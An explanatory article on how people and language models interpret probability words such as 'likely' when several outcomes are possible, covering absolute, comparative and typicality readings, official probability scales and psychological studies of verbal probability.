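# How language models and their users interpret probability words when there are many possible outcomes

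## What can "likely" mean when there are more than two outcomes?

A probability word, such as "likely", "probably" or "unlikely", expresses a degree of chance without a number. Weather forecasters, doctors and intelligence analysts rely on these words, and so do language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Psychologists have asked people which numbers the words stand for since at least the 1960s. *What is a "likely" amount?* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) puts the usual answer for "likely" at around 70 percent, and in any case above 50. Many questions have more than two possible answers, but the paper points out that people who give this figure typically have in mind an event that either happens or does not.

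Suppose a patient's symptoms fit five diagnoses, exactly one of which is correct. Diagnosis A has a probability of 35 percent, B 25, C 20, D 12 and E 8. Is A likely?

Two doctors could agree on the probabilities of all five diagnoses and still disagree about whether A is "likely", because the word has an absolute and a comparative reading. On the absolute reading, "likely" means that the outcome's own probability is high, usually well above one half. A falls short because the other four diagnoses add up to 65 percent, so a doctor could fairly tell the patient that A is probably not the cause. On the comparative reading, "likely" means that the outcome is more probable than its rivals, whatever its own probability. A is likely in this sense because it leads B by ten points, and a doctor who can order only one test today might sensibly test for it.

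The gap between the two readings grows with the number of outcomes. The most probable of five outcomes can have a probability just above 20 percent, and the most probable of twenty can be just above 5 percent. At most one outcome can exceed 50 percent, and often none does.

"Most likely" can mean either "more likely than any other outcome" or "very likely", so adding "most" does not always make the comparison explicit. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which compares how language models and people express uncertainty, includes a table of numbers pooled from earlier studies of people. The table lists "most likely" at 85 percent, the same as "very likely" to the nearest point, and "probable" at 68 percent. The figure for "most likely" is based on a count of only 27, against 2,311 for "probable". It fits the second meaning, as in "it will most likely rain", but not the first, since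 diagnosis A is the most likely of the five at 35 percent.

### Amounts and typical values

Costs, dates and temperatures can take so many values that a single one hardly ever has a high probability. Teigen and colleagues based some of their experiments on a real road project in Norway, with a middle cost estimate of £110 million. The project's analysts saw a 15 percent chance that the road would cost less than £75 million and a 15 percent chance that it would cost more than £145 million, at the exchange rate the researchers used. The chance that it costs exactly £110 million is close to zero, so that figure is not likely on the absolute reading. A wide enough range can be likely, since there is a 70 percent chance that the cost falls between £75 million and £145 million.

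Yet an engineer could naturally say "the likely cost is £100 million to £120 million." Suppose the cost follows a normal distribution (a symmetric bell curve), with about a 23 percent chance of falling in that range, a 38 percent chance of falling below it and a 38 percent chance of falling above it. The range is less probable than either alternative, but the engineer can still call it likely because it surrounds the peak. On this typicality reading, "likely" means that the outcome is representative of the distribution, such as a value near its peak or middle.

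Teigen and colleagues found in experiments that people use "likely" in this way, and they connect this with a general rule of conversation that a message should be informative enough to be useful. A forecast of £0 to £200 million is almost certain to be right, but it is little help to anyone setting a budget. In their own example, "rain is likely" may well mean a 70 percent chance of rain, while "5 mm of rain is likely" leaves the probability of that amount open and may mean only that 5 mm is a representative figure.

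The typicality reading is less precise than the other two. The peak, median and average are the same on a symmetric curve but differ on a lopsided one, where several values may count as typical. Diagnoses have no order and therefore no middle, so a typical diagnosis is hard to distinguish from the most common one.

### The most probable option depends on the partition

A partition is a way of dividing the possibilities into separate outcomes, for example rain or no rain, or five ranges of rainfall. The focal outcome is the one that a statement or question is about, as opposed to its rivals. In the medical example the focal outcome is A, and its lead depends on a choice of partition that a doctor could have made differently. Suppose that B and C are both viral infections and the doctor lists them as one item, or that A comes in two subtypes and the doctor lists each separately:

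| Partition | Probabilities (percent) | Most probable |
|---|---|---|
| Five diagnoses | A 35, B 25, C 20, D 12, E 8 | A |
| B and C merged | B or C 45, A 35, D 12, E 8 | B or C |
| A split into two subtypes | B 25, first subtype of A 20, C 20, second subtype of A 15, D 12, E 8 | B |
| A against everything else | Not A 65, A 35 | Not A |

The patient is the same in every row, and the total probability of A is always 35 percent. On the absolute reading, whether A counts as "likely" is therefore also the same in every row.

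When the outcomes are amounts, the choice of how to divide them is even freer, because nothing fixes where one range should stop and the next begin. Teigen and colleagues created a fictional forecast of sea-level rise around Iceland by 2100. In steps of ten centimeters, the most likely range is 100–109 cm, with 15.0 percent, and the ranges on either side have 13.5 and 13.6 percent. If everything below 100–109 cm is merged into one outcome and everything above it into another, the lower outcome has 42.1 percent and the upper one 42.9, so the middle range becomes the least likely of the three. If the middle range is then widened to 90–119 cm, it is the most likely again, with 42.1 percent against 28.6 for the lower range and 29.3 for the upper.

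The same is true of unordered categories. In another of their examples, an examiner draws a question from a bank of 100, of which 25 concern the United Kingdom and 20 Russia. The United Kingdom is the most frequent single country, but Canada, France, Germany and Italy tie with it if they are grouped, since they also account for 25 questions. The remaining 30 concern Japan and the United States, so those two come first if they are grouped.

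Readers therefore cannot fully interpret a comparative "likely" until they know which other outcomes were considered. The absolute reading does not depend on how those other outcomes are divided, but it does depend on how broadly the speaker defines the focal outcome. For example, "a viral infection" can be likely when no particular virus is. Typicality depends less on how the tails are grouped, since 100–109 cm contains the peak of the sea-level curve whether the rest is divided into two outcomes or twenty.

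### Why two outcomes hide the difference

When the only two possibilities are that an event happens or doesn't, the event is the more probable outcome exactly when its probability is greater than one half. An outcome that is likely in the comparative sense is therefore also more probable than not, and the two readings can differ only in a narrow range of probabilities. For instance, a 55 percent chance of rain is higher than the chance of a dry day, but someone who reserves "likely" for 66 percent and up would not call rain likely.

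The more typical outcome is usually the more probable one too. Teigen and colleagues cut their cost curve at £80 million. Costs above the cut include most of the curve and the average, so "more than £80 million" is likely on any reading, while costs below it are both improbable and unusual. The same holds for any single cut through a range of values, because the side that contains the median always holds at least half of the probability. An exception is "between 100 and 109 cm, or not", which also divides the values into two outcomes, but the typical one has a probability of only 15 percent.

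### What the official scales assume

Several public bodies have set numerical ranges for probability words so that writers and readers mean the same thing by them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "likely" as 66 to 100 percent, with deliberately fuzzy boundaries. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), which American intelligence agencies follow, defines "likely" and "probable" as 55 to 80 percent. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (2016), which a standards catalogue now lists as inactive, uses 60 to 90 percent. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) uses about 55 to about 75 percent.

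| Scale | "Likely" | Term at or near the middle | Term for diagnosis A (35%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC (Mastrandrea and colleagues) | 66–100% | "about as likely as not", 33–66% | "about as likely as not" |
| Directive 203 (ODNI) | 55–80% | "roughly even chance", 45–55% | "unlikely" |
| NATO | 60–90% | "even chance", 40–60% | "unlikely" |
| UK government | about 55–75% | "realistic possibility", about 40% to under 50% | "unlikely" |

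The four ranges for "likely" overlap only from 66 to 75 percent. All four scales use the absolute reading, and the last column shows the result when there are five outcomes. The leading diagnosis is "unlikely" on three of the scales. None of the five diagnoses is "likely" on any scale, although the patient certainly has one of the five.

The terms for the middle of the scale most plainly assume two outcomes. "About as likely as not" compares an outcome with a single alternative, that it doesn't occur. An "even chance" equals 50 percent only when there are two outcomes. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) gives the example of a raffle in which every player holds one ticket. The players have an even chance in the everyday sense, but if there are ten of them, each has a 10 percent chance of winning, which NATO places at the boundary between "unlikely" and "highly unlikely".

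Mastrandrea and colleagues do mention alternatives, writing that if an outcome is likely, all the alternatives are "unlikely", which means 0 to 33 percent. This is correct, apart from the fuzzy boundary, because an outcome with a probability of 66 percent or more leaves at most about a third for all the others together. The converse is false, since every rival of diagnosis A is unlikely but A is still not likely. Directive 203 goes further by calling for analysts to identify plausible alternative hypotheses and address how likely they are, but the only terms it provides for this are those on its scale for single events.

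A scale that translates probability words into numbers can be used with any number of outcomes, because each outcome either happens or doesn't. A writer who labels each of five diagnoses by its own probability is applying the scale correctly. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre conclude that such translations are valid only for events with two outcomes, which is too strong as a claim about the scales' logic. Their conclusion is better taken as a claim about language. When there are several possible outcomes, speakers and readers do not keep to using the words for each outcome's own probability.

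The IPCC usually turns amounts into two-outcome questions, since its scale can apply to whether a value lies inside or outside a given range. Its sixth assessment put the best estimate of equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, at 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. "Likely" applies to the range, which is wide enough to justify the word, and not to the central value. The IPCC's guidance adds that authors who know enough should preferably give the full probability distribution without the probability words. Even so, Teigen and colleagues found an IPCC sentence stating that sea level in the last interglacial period was "likely 4 to 6 m higher" than in the 20th century. Readers with the scale at hand will understand a probability of at least 66 percent, but others may well take the range as a best guess.

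### Questions that people put to chatbots

People ask chatbots questions with many possible answers, such as what is causing a rash, who will win a tournament, or how much a new roof will cost. If a chatbot replies "this is likely eczema," the user may take "likely" to mean that eczema has a 70 percent chance, or only that it is more probable than any other diagnosis. The favorite in a tournament of 32 teams may have an 18 percent chance of winning, and "likely around $12,000" for the roof may describe the middle of a wide range of prices. A user who takes "likely" to mean 70 percent has less reason to see a doctor about the other possibilities or to set money aside for a higher bill. Teigen and colleagues worry about the same thing in public planning, where calling a figure "likely" may discourage planners from preparing for outcomes that are just as probable.

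Such a reply is an example of verbalized confidence, a model's own statement, in words or numbers, of how sure it is of its answer. Researchers judge these statements by their calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that turn out right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70 of every 100 answers to which it gives 70 percent. To check a word this way, a researcher must first turn it into a number, and the result depends on how the researcher reads the word. If a chatbot sees 100 patients like the one above, gets all five probabilities exactly right, and each time calls diagnosis A "likely" because A is the most probable, it will be right about 35 times. A researcher who counts "likely" as 70 percent will record severe overconfidence, even though the chatbot's probabilities were correct and only its use of "likely" differed from the researcher's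 scale.

Tests that ask for a number for each probability word can miss the comparative reading. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a test in which language models receive eleven probability words, one at a time, and rate each from 0 (the event never happens) to 100 (it always happens). The prompt mentions no other outcomes to compare with. A model could answer 70 for "likely" on such a test and still use the word for a diagnosis with a probability of 35 percent. People do much the same. Teigen and colleagues' participants often chose "likely" ranges that held less than half of the distribution, then estimated the probability of those ranges at 60 to 70 percent.

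## How is the meaning of a probability word measured?

Psychologists can ask people to give a number for a probability word, to rate how well the word describes various probabilities, or to pick the outcome it fits from a set of outcomes with known probabilities. Most of the evidence comes from the first two methods, which normally don't include the rival outcomes that the comparative reading depends on.

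### Asking for a number

In a translation study, participants see a probability word, either alone or in a sentence, and give the probability they think it expresses. The researcher then computes the average answer for each word and how much the answers vary. For example, Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, asked 43 Norwegian students what probability a speaker has in mind when saying "It is possible that the laptop battery will last 3 hours." The average answer was 53 percent, with a standard deviation of 18 points. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of the students answered below 35 percent or above 71 percent.

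An early study of this kind was Lichtenstein and Newman's *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities* (1967), in which 188 people assigned probabilities to 41 words and phrases. The result was 79 percent for "quite likely" and 11 percent for "quite unlikely." Subtracting 79 from 100 would have given 21 percent for "quite unlikely," so researchers have to measure negative phrases separately.

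Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, compiled averages for 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, physicians, science writers and others. Most averages varied only modestly from study to study. One exception was "possible", which people understood in clearly different ways.

Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, pooled 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 using a random-effects model, which allows each study to have its own true average and estimates the mean of those averages. The estimates for their 35 expressions are spread fairly evenly from 7 percent for "impossible" to 95 percent for "definite". Averages near the ends of the scale tend to move inward, because people who don't answer 0, for example, can only answer higher. For 29 of the 35 expressions, the averages differed between studies by more than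 chance would explain. Mosteller and Youtz could still be right that most differences are modest, since a small difference can be statistically clear. But Vogel and colleagues consider the variation a serious limitation, partly because they had to combine studies that presented words alone with studies that gave a medical or other context.

People can assign very different probabilities to the same word in different contexts. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes an experiment with American weather forecasters, whose official scale allowed "chance" only for rain probabilities of 30 to 50 percent. The forecasters took "chance" to mean 39 percent on average when it referred to a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, but 18 percent when it referred to life-threatening effects of a flu shot. Their answers evidently reflected their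 knowledge that sprains are common and such reactions are rare.

The largest of these datasets comes from an online quiz by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. It contains over 150,000 judgments from more than 5,000 people. In one part, participants chose which of two phrases conveys a higher probability, and Kucharski computed how often each phrase won. Nobody put "almost no chance" above "will happen", but "could happen" and "might happen" split the votes almost evenly. In the other part, participants gave each phrase a percentage. More than half of the answers were multiples of 10 and almost a third ended in 5, so an answer of 70 may often mean "about 70". The phrase with the most varied answers was "realistic possibility", one of the terms on the British government's scale.

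With both parts, Kucharski could check whether people's choices agreed with the percentages they gave. However, the choices do not test the comparative reading, because participants compared phrases with each other rather than comparing an outcome with the other possible outcomes.

Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, asked people for the best single number and the range of acceptable numbers for each of 18 expressions. They also reversed the task by giving people percentages from 5 to 95 and asking which expressions were appropriate for each. The results of the two tasks agreed closely, and "likely" and "probable" were numerically interchangeable.

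Two further sources add figures for common words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses the results of Vogel and colleagues to assign each word a range of probabilities. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* gives the range that contains the middle half of people's answers in a survey. That survey had 123 participants, according to *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022).

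| Word | Typical value | Spread between people |
|---|---|---|
| "likely" | around 70% in Teigen and colleagues' summary; 55–70% in the ranges of Eikema and colleagues | answers from 50 to 95% in the study by Reagan and colleagues |
| "probable" | 68% in the pooled figures of *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* | middle half of answers 60–75% in the University of Illinois survey |
| "possible" | 53% in the study by Juanchich and colleagues; 40–55% in the ranges of Eikema and colleagues | standard deviation of 18 points in the study by Juanchich and colleagues |
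| "unlikely" | 20–30% in the ranges of Eikema and colleagues | middle half of answers 10–30% in the University of Illinois survey |

The spreads are not directly comparable because the full range of answers is always at least as wide as the middle half. They also measure how much people differ from each other, not the range of probabilities a single person would accept for a word.

### Measuring how well a word fits

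Someone who answers 70% for "likely" may find 65% or 80% almost as good. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) captured this vagueness by measuring membership functions. A membership function is a curve that shows how well a word describes each probability from 0 to 1. The fit is 0 for a probability the word does not describe at all and 1 for one it describes perfectly. The curve is not a probability distribution, so the area under it need not be 1.

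Wallsten and colleagues obtained these curves by having people compare pairs of probabilities. *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* (Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox, 1987) used the same procedure with 20 graduate students, who saw spinners on a computer screen. Each spinner had two possible outcomes, red and yellow, and the size of the yellow sector showed the focal probability without a number.

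On each trial, participants saw a word such as "likely" above two spinners with different chances of landing on yellow. They moved an arrow toward the spinner whose chance the word described better. They moved it slightly if there was little difference and all the way if the word fit that spinner very much better. Each word was tested with six probabilities, so participants judged 15 pairs per word.

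To compute the curve, the researcher scores each comparison from −1 to 1, with 0 for an arrow left in the middle, and averages each spinner's scores. Suppose someone judges "likely" for spinners with 50, 77 and 95 percent yellow. She prefers 77 to 50 by 0.8, 95 to 50 by 0.4, and 77 to 95 by 0.4. If each spinner also gets a 0 for the comparison with itself, the averages are −0.4 for 50 percent, 0.4 for 77 and 0 for 95. Only the differences between these averages are meaningful, so the researcher can shift and rescale them until the highest is 1 and none is negative. Adding 0.4 and dividing by 0.8 gives a fit of 0 for 50 percent, 1 for 77 and 0.5 for 95.

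Rapoport and colleagues used six spinners for "likely", from 50 to 95 percent. With all six, the same hypothetical person's curve could look like this:

| Probability of yellow | 50% | 59% | 68% | 77% | 86% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit of "likely" | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Wallsten and Budescu describe several ways to summarize such a curve. One is its peak, here 77 percent. Another is an average of the probabilities, weighted by how well the word fits them:

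W = Σ p·μ(p) / Σ μ(p)

Here p is a probability, μ(p) is the fit of the word at that probability, and Σ means the sum over all the spinners. For this curve W is 2.586 / 3.3, or about 78 percent. A measure of vagueness, which works like a variance, is

V² = Σ (p − W)²·μ(p) / Σ μ(p)

This comes to about 0.011, and its square root is about 11 percentage points. A researcher can also set a minimum fit. With a minimum of 0.5, "likely" covers the four spinners from 68 to 95 percent.

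Rapoport and colleagues obtained two curves from each participant for each word, one from pairs and one from direct ratings of single spinners. Of the 40 curves for "likely" and "probable", 20 had a single peak, 17 rose throughout, two fell and one was irregular. Some people therefore think "likely" fits 95 percent best, while others think 95 percent is too high for the word. Adding "very" removed most of the disagreement, and 17 of 20 curves rose throughout. For "unlikely" and "improbable", 21 of 40 curves had a single peak and 16 fell throughout. "Possible" again varied the most. It had 22 single-peaked curves, six that rose, three that fell and nine that were irregular.

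Each person's curves were similar in two sessions a day or two apart, with an average correlation of 0.86, so the differences between people were more than noise. Rapoport and colleagues consider it meaningless to average different people's curves. For example, the average of a curve that rises throughout and one that peaks at 70 percent may not match any individual's curve.

How vague a word appears depends partly on the task. Direct ratings and pair comparisons generally produced curves of the same shape, but in 52 of 100 cases direct ratings gave consistently higher values for how well the word fit, which makes a word look vaguer. Rapoport and colleagues suspect that the pair comparisons are more accurate, because they agreed better with a separate task in which participants ranked all six spinners.

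There is good evidence that the curves capture something real. According to Wallsten and Budescu, the 1986 study used them to predict how people would judge two phrases shown with a single spinner. Later studies found that the curves helped to predict how quickly people compared probabilities and how much they bid for lotteries. Wallsten and colleagues had also asked participants directly for the lowest and highest probability that each word could express. The typical gap between the two was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and over 50 for "possible".

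### Asking which outcome a word fits

In the which-outcome method, participants see a distribution and choose the outcome that a probability word describes, rather than choosing a probability for a given outcome, as is usual.

Juanchich and colleagues showed people a bar chart of how long laptop batteries had lasted in a test. In one experiment, the durations ran from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in half-hour steps, and the middle duration was the most common. Participants completed a sentence such as "It is possible that the battery will last ... hours" with the number that seemed most natural. The researchers numbered the outcomes from 1 for the shortest to 5 for the longest and averaged the choices to compare the results for batteries with those for other products. They could also read the probability of each chosen outcome from the chart.

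This probability can differ greatly from the one people give in a translation study. In earlier experiments, for instance, most people chose the longest duration as "possible", although only 5 to 10 percent of batteries lasted that long.

It can be unclear which event a completed sentence describes. A battery that runs for 3.5 hours has also run for 2, so "will last 2 hours" could mean exactly two hours or at least two. The bar above 2 hours gives the probability only for "exactly two hours". Juanchich and colleagues therefore let participants add "at least", "around", "exactly" or "up to" to their answers. The problem does not arise with categories, such as the color of a randomly chosen car.

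A second difficulty is that the method collects only the best answer, not every acceptable one. Suppose a researcher shows people the five diagnoses from the earlier example and asks which is likely. People with a comparative reading will choose A because it is the most probable. People with an absolute reading may well choose A too, since its 35 percent comes closest to what they mean by "likely". To tell the two readings apart, the researcher could ask whether each diagnosis is likely, or allow the answer "none of them".

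### Adding the rivals to the curve

An outcome with a probability of 0.3 might have seven alternatives with a probability of 0.1 each, or one alternative with a probability of 0.7. On the comparative reading, the outcome is likely in the first case but not in the second. A membership function gives "likely" the same fit in both cases, because its only input is the outcome's own probability. A translation study cannot detect the difference either.

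The remedy is to let the fit depend on the rivals too. Let q be the probability of the strongest rival. A simple formula for the fit is

F(p, q) = (1 − w)·μ(p) + w·c(p, q)

Here μ(p) is the ordinary membership function, and c(p, q) is 1 if p is greater than q and 0 otherwise. The weight w, from 0 to 1, sets how much the comparison matters. The formula gives a purely absolute reading when w is 0 and a purely comparative one when w is 1. If w is 0.5 and μ(0.3) is 0, an outcome with probability 0.3 has a fit of 0.5 against seven rivals with probability 0.1 each, and a fit of 0 against one rival with probability 0.7.

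The comparison could also be gradual, so that "likely" fits better as an outcome's lead over its rival grows. It would then matter whether people judge the lead by subtraction or by division. An outcome with a probability of 0.3 against a rival's 0.1 has the same lead by subtraction as one with 0.6 against 0.4, but it is three times as probable as its rival instead of one and a half times. A more general formula would include the probability of every rival, since being just ahead of one rival may feel different from being just ahead of six. For amounts, it would also need a measure of how close a value is to the peak or middle of the distribution, to allow for the typicality reading.

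Researchers cannot estimate w from spinners with two sectors. Because q is always 1 − p, each focal probability appears with only one rival probability, and the measured curve combines the effects of both. The problem is worse for "likely" because Rapoport and colleagues showed no spinner below 50 percent. The formula above adds the same bonus of w to every spinner over 50 percent for being ahead, so w cancels out when the researcher compares those spinners with each other.

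To separate the two effects, a researcher could keep yellow at 30 percent of the spinner and make the other 70 percent either one red sector or seven sectors of different colors. If people rate "likely" as a better description of yellow when there are seven other sectors, the word's meaning depends on how the remaining probability is divided. If the ratings stay the same, the ordinary curve is enough to describe the meaning.

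Wallsten and Budescu cite experiments by Tsao and Wallsten in which membership functions changed depending on whether there were two or four possible outcomes. The change was clearest for words that express low or medium probabilities, so it is weaker evidence about "likely". Changing the number of outcomes can also change the probability of the strongest alternative. If one outcome has a probability of 30 percent, the alternative has 70 percent when there are two outcomes, but the alternatives could have about 23 percent each when there are four. To find out which change matters, a researcher could use four outcomes throughout, keep one at 30 percent, and compare alternatives of 60, 5 and 5 percent with alternatives of 24, 23 and 23 percent.

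## When do people call one of several separate outcomes likely?

Windschitl and Wells (1998), in *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*, tested whether an outcome with a fixed probability seems more or less likely depending on how the other outcomes share the rest. Students read that they held 21 of 88 tickets in an imaginary raffle, a 23.9 percent chance of winning. For half of them, the five other players held 14, 13, 15, 12 and 13 tickets, so the student held the most. For the other half, the other players held 52, 6, 2, 2 and 5, so one player held more than half of all the tickets.

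Ninety-six students chose one of eleven phrases to rate how likely they were to win, from "impossible" (scored as 0) through "as likely as unlikely" (5) to "certain" (10). The average was 6.1 for students who held the most tickets and 5.3 for those facing a rival with 52. Another 96 students answered with percentages in steps of ten, which the researchers also scored from 0 to 10. Their averages were 3.3 and 3.1 respectively, a difference that chance could easily explain.

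People's certainty about an outcome depends on how its alternatives share the remaining probability, even when the total stays the same. Windschitl and Wells call this the alternative-outcomes effect, and they found it again in two other stories. In one, a girl takes a cookie from a jar without looking. Two of the nine cookies are chocolate chip, and the other seven are either all different or all oatmeal. In the other, Randy cleans 30 of a university's 50 classrooms each week, and a teacher wonders who cleaned a particular room. Either four students share the other 20 rooms or one student cleans them all.

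| Outcome | Rivals | Rating in words | Rating in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the raffle (23.9%) | 15, 14, 13, 13 and 12 tickets | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Winning the raffle (23.9%) | 52, 6, 5, 2 and 2 tickets | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Chocolate-chip cookie (22.2%) | seven kinds, one cookie each | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Chocolate-chip cookie (22.2%) | seven oatmeal cookies | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Randy cleaned the room (60%) | 7, 5, 5 and 3 rooms | 13.9 | 12.3 |
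| Randy cleaned the room (60%) | 20 rooms | 11.9 | 11.7 |

The ratings for Randy are on a 21-point scale, so they are not comparable with the others.

Neither the absolute nor the comparative reading explains these ratings by itself. If people used only the absolute reading, their ratings in words would not depend on the rivals, but they do. If people used only the comparative reading, they would call a chocolate-chip cookie likely when it is the most common kind, but their average rating of 4.2 is closest to "slightly unlikely". Randy is the most probable cleaner in both versions, so being ahead cannot explain why his rating differs between them. The ratings seem to depend on both the outcome's own probability and the size of its lead.

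### Why bad arithmetic is not the explanation

The raffle story did not give the total number of tickets, so students had to add six numbers. If they overestimated the total when one of the numbers was 52, they would have underestimated their chance of winning. The percentages they gave hardly changed, which suggests they did not overestimate the total, but people might add carefully only when they have to give a percentage. The cookie jar is better evidence because few students would miscount nine cookies.

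Windschitl and Wells then ran an experiment that required no arithmetic. They asked 152 students to imagine living in Sunbury, a town on the coast of Georgia, as a hurricane approached. Each student saw one of two weather maps, both of which gave a 27 percent chance that the hurricane would strike Sunbury. One map gave the other sections of the coast chances of 17, 17, 16, 15, 5 and 3 percent. The other map had only two other sections, with chances of 70 and 3 percent. Students who saw the map with more sections were more concerned, averaging 7.0 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 6.1 for those who saw the other map.

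The borders between the sections were arbitrary, so where a mapmaker draws them can affect how worried people are about the same risk. People's average stated inclination to flee to a relative's home inland was 7.3 with both maps, although the researchers had predicted a difference. They suggest that certainty may matter less for deciding to leave than for how worried people are.

### Comparing an outcome with its strongest rival

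Windschitl and Wells propose that people form a quick impression of how likely the focal outcome is by comparing it with its rivals one at a time, and that the strongest rival affects this impression most. They regard this as a sensible shortcut. If one rival has far more support than the focal outcome, it is unwise to expect the latter. If even the strongest rival has far less support, expecting the focal outcome is often reasonable, but the shortcut fails when many weak rivals add up to a high probability.

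They also tested whether people are especially interested in the strongest rival. Students imagined holding 30 raffle tickets and saw how they ranked among five players, but not how many tickets the others had. They could ask how many tickets one other player held. Of the 137 students with a preference, 118 chose the strongest rival, and most did so whether they ranked first, third or last.

In *The Influence of Alternative Outcomes on Gut-Level Perceptions of Certainty*, Windschitl and Young (2001) showed students a series of raffles with six players and asked them to rate how they felt about their chances "at a gut level", from 1 (not good at all) to 9 (very good). In the first experiment, the average rating was 6.72 when every rival was far behind, 6.00 when the strongest rival was just behind, and 5.29 when that rival was ahead, even though the student's chance of winning was the same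 in all three cases.

The strongest rival gained between nine and ten tickets on average at each step, and the rating fell by about 0.7 each time, so losing the lead made no extra difference. A formula for how well "likely" fits would miss this pattern if it added a fixed bonus for being ahead, as the simple one in the previous section does. A formula whose bonus grows with the lead could match it.

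In another experiment, the researchers added the same number of tickets to different rivals. The average rating fell by 1.07 when the strongest rival received them and by 0.41 when the second strongest did. When the four weakest rivals shared them, it fell by only 0.11, which could be chance. The strongest rival thus had more than twice the influence of the next one. Windschitl and Young summarize the comparison as

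F / (F + A₁)

where F is the support for the focal outcome, such as its number of tickets, and A₁ is the support for the strongest rival. The formula ignores all other rivals. In the original raffle it gives 21/36, or 0.58, when the strongest rival has 15 tickets, and 21/73, or 0.29, when that rival has 52. For diagnosis A in the first section, with a probability of 35 percent against 25 for B, it gives 0.58. If the doctor merges B and C into one item with 45 percent, the result drops to 0.44, although A is no less probable.

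The formula measures a lead by division, so giving a rival ten extra tickets matters more when both players have 10 than when both have 1,000. Windschitl and Young give this as a reason to use division, but they don't report how well a formula using subtraction would fit their data.

The formula accounted for 82 percent of the variation in average ratings between raffles in the first experiment, while the true probability of winning accounted for 39 percent. When the student had a weak position, usually with fewer tickets than any rival, the formula accounted for 60 percent and the true probability for 91 percent. The comparison may therefore matter more for leading outcomes, which people are most tempted to call likely. It is unclear from these averages whether each student combined the two approaches or different students used different ones.

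### Adding weak rivals

Adding very weak rivals can make the focal outcome seem more likely, although the formula predicts no difference because it ignores every rival but the strongest. In *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment*, Windschitl and Chambers (2004) asked students to rate their chances of winning raffles. In one example, the students had 45 tickets and a single rival had 53, and the average rating was 4.65 out of 9. With three more players holding 3, 4 and 3 tickets, it was 5.79, although the true chance of winning had fallen from 46 to 42 percent. Adding such weak players raised the average at least slightly in all eight sets of raffles. Adding players of middling strength had no reliable effect overall.

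Windschitl and Chambers think that the weak players make the student's own position look stronger by contrast. They found a similar effect when students rated how much American children like pizza compared with all dinner foods. Students gave pizza and the experiment's other leading items higher ratings right after reading a list with unpopular options, such as eggplant parmesan and grilled fish.

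Naming more rivals can also make an outcome seem less likely. In other research that Windschitl and Young discuss, people gave more total support to an African winner of the Boston Marathon when the question listed Kenya, Ethiopia and other countries separately, which would leave less support for everyone else. Windschitl and Young suggest that people think of possibilities they would otherwise overlook when they read such a list, whereas in a raffle they can already see every player. They had not tested this explanation directly. If it is correct, a list of rare diseases could make diagnosis A seem less likely to a doctor who had forgotten them, but more likely to one who already knew how rare they were.

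### When all outcomes have equal chances

People may describe each of n equally probable outcomes as probable, even though each has a probability of only 1/n. Teigen (2001), in *When Equal Chances = Good Chances*, calls this the equiprobability effect, which he first described in 1988. Windschitl and Young summarize it as people often feeling quite optimistic about an outcome when all its alternatives are equally probable, but not when the alternatives have unequal probabilities. For example, if five equally qualified people apply for a job, each has a 20 percent chance, but a friend of any applicant might say that the applicant will probably get it.

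Teigen's explanation is that people consider whether anything could cause the outcome and whether anything would prevent it. Each of the five applicants is qualified for the job, and no favorite would stop her from getting it, so her chances seem good. If a much stronger sixth person applied, the other five would no longer seem to have a good chance.

Another possible explanation is that people compare each outcome only with its strongest rival. When all the outcomes are equally likely, F / (F + A₁) is one half however many there are, so each should seem about as likely as not. That is higher than 1/n when there are more than two outcomes, but it does not explain why people would call an outcome probable rather than as likely as not.

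Both accounts fit the results of a study in which Windschitl and Wells gave 80 students a choice between two raffles for $20. Each raffle had 25 places, and the student would hold one. In one, a player called Kirk Way held seven places, while in the other nobody appeared to hold more than one. The chance of winning was 4 percent in both, but 65 percent of the students chose the raffle without Kirk Way. Of those 52 students, 28 gave reasons that mentioned or suggested a comparison with him. Kirk Way could equally well be an obstacle in Teigen's sense.

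The two accounts make different predictions when support for every outcome rises together. Comparing the five applicants gives the same result whether all are excellent or all are mediocre, but an excellent applicant has more in her favor. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, studied a similar case with two finalists for a political award. Students read about two strong candidates or two weak ones and rated each candidate's chances using the same eleven phrases as Windschitl and Wells. The sum of the two ratings averaged 12.4 for strong candidates and 10.3 for weak ones.

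This result is hard to explain if people only compare the candidates with each other. But it does not establish that they think about causes. Windschitl instead proposes that people give too little weight to the evidence for the rival when they judge a candidate. The causal account is also less precise about raffles, since it gives no way to calculate how large an obstacle a rival with 16 tickets is to someone with 17.

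### Words and numbers give different answers

In the first three studies by Windschitl and Wells, the arrangement of the rivals had a statistically significant effect on the ratings in words but not on the percentages. Two similar effects can fall on either side of the significance threshold, so this does not prove that the two scales respond differently. When the researchers tested the difference between the scales directly, it was significant only for the cookies.

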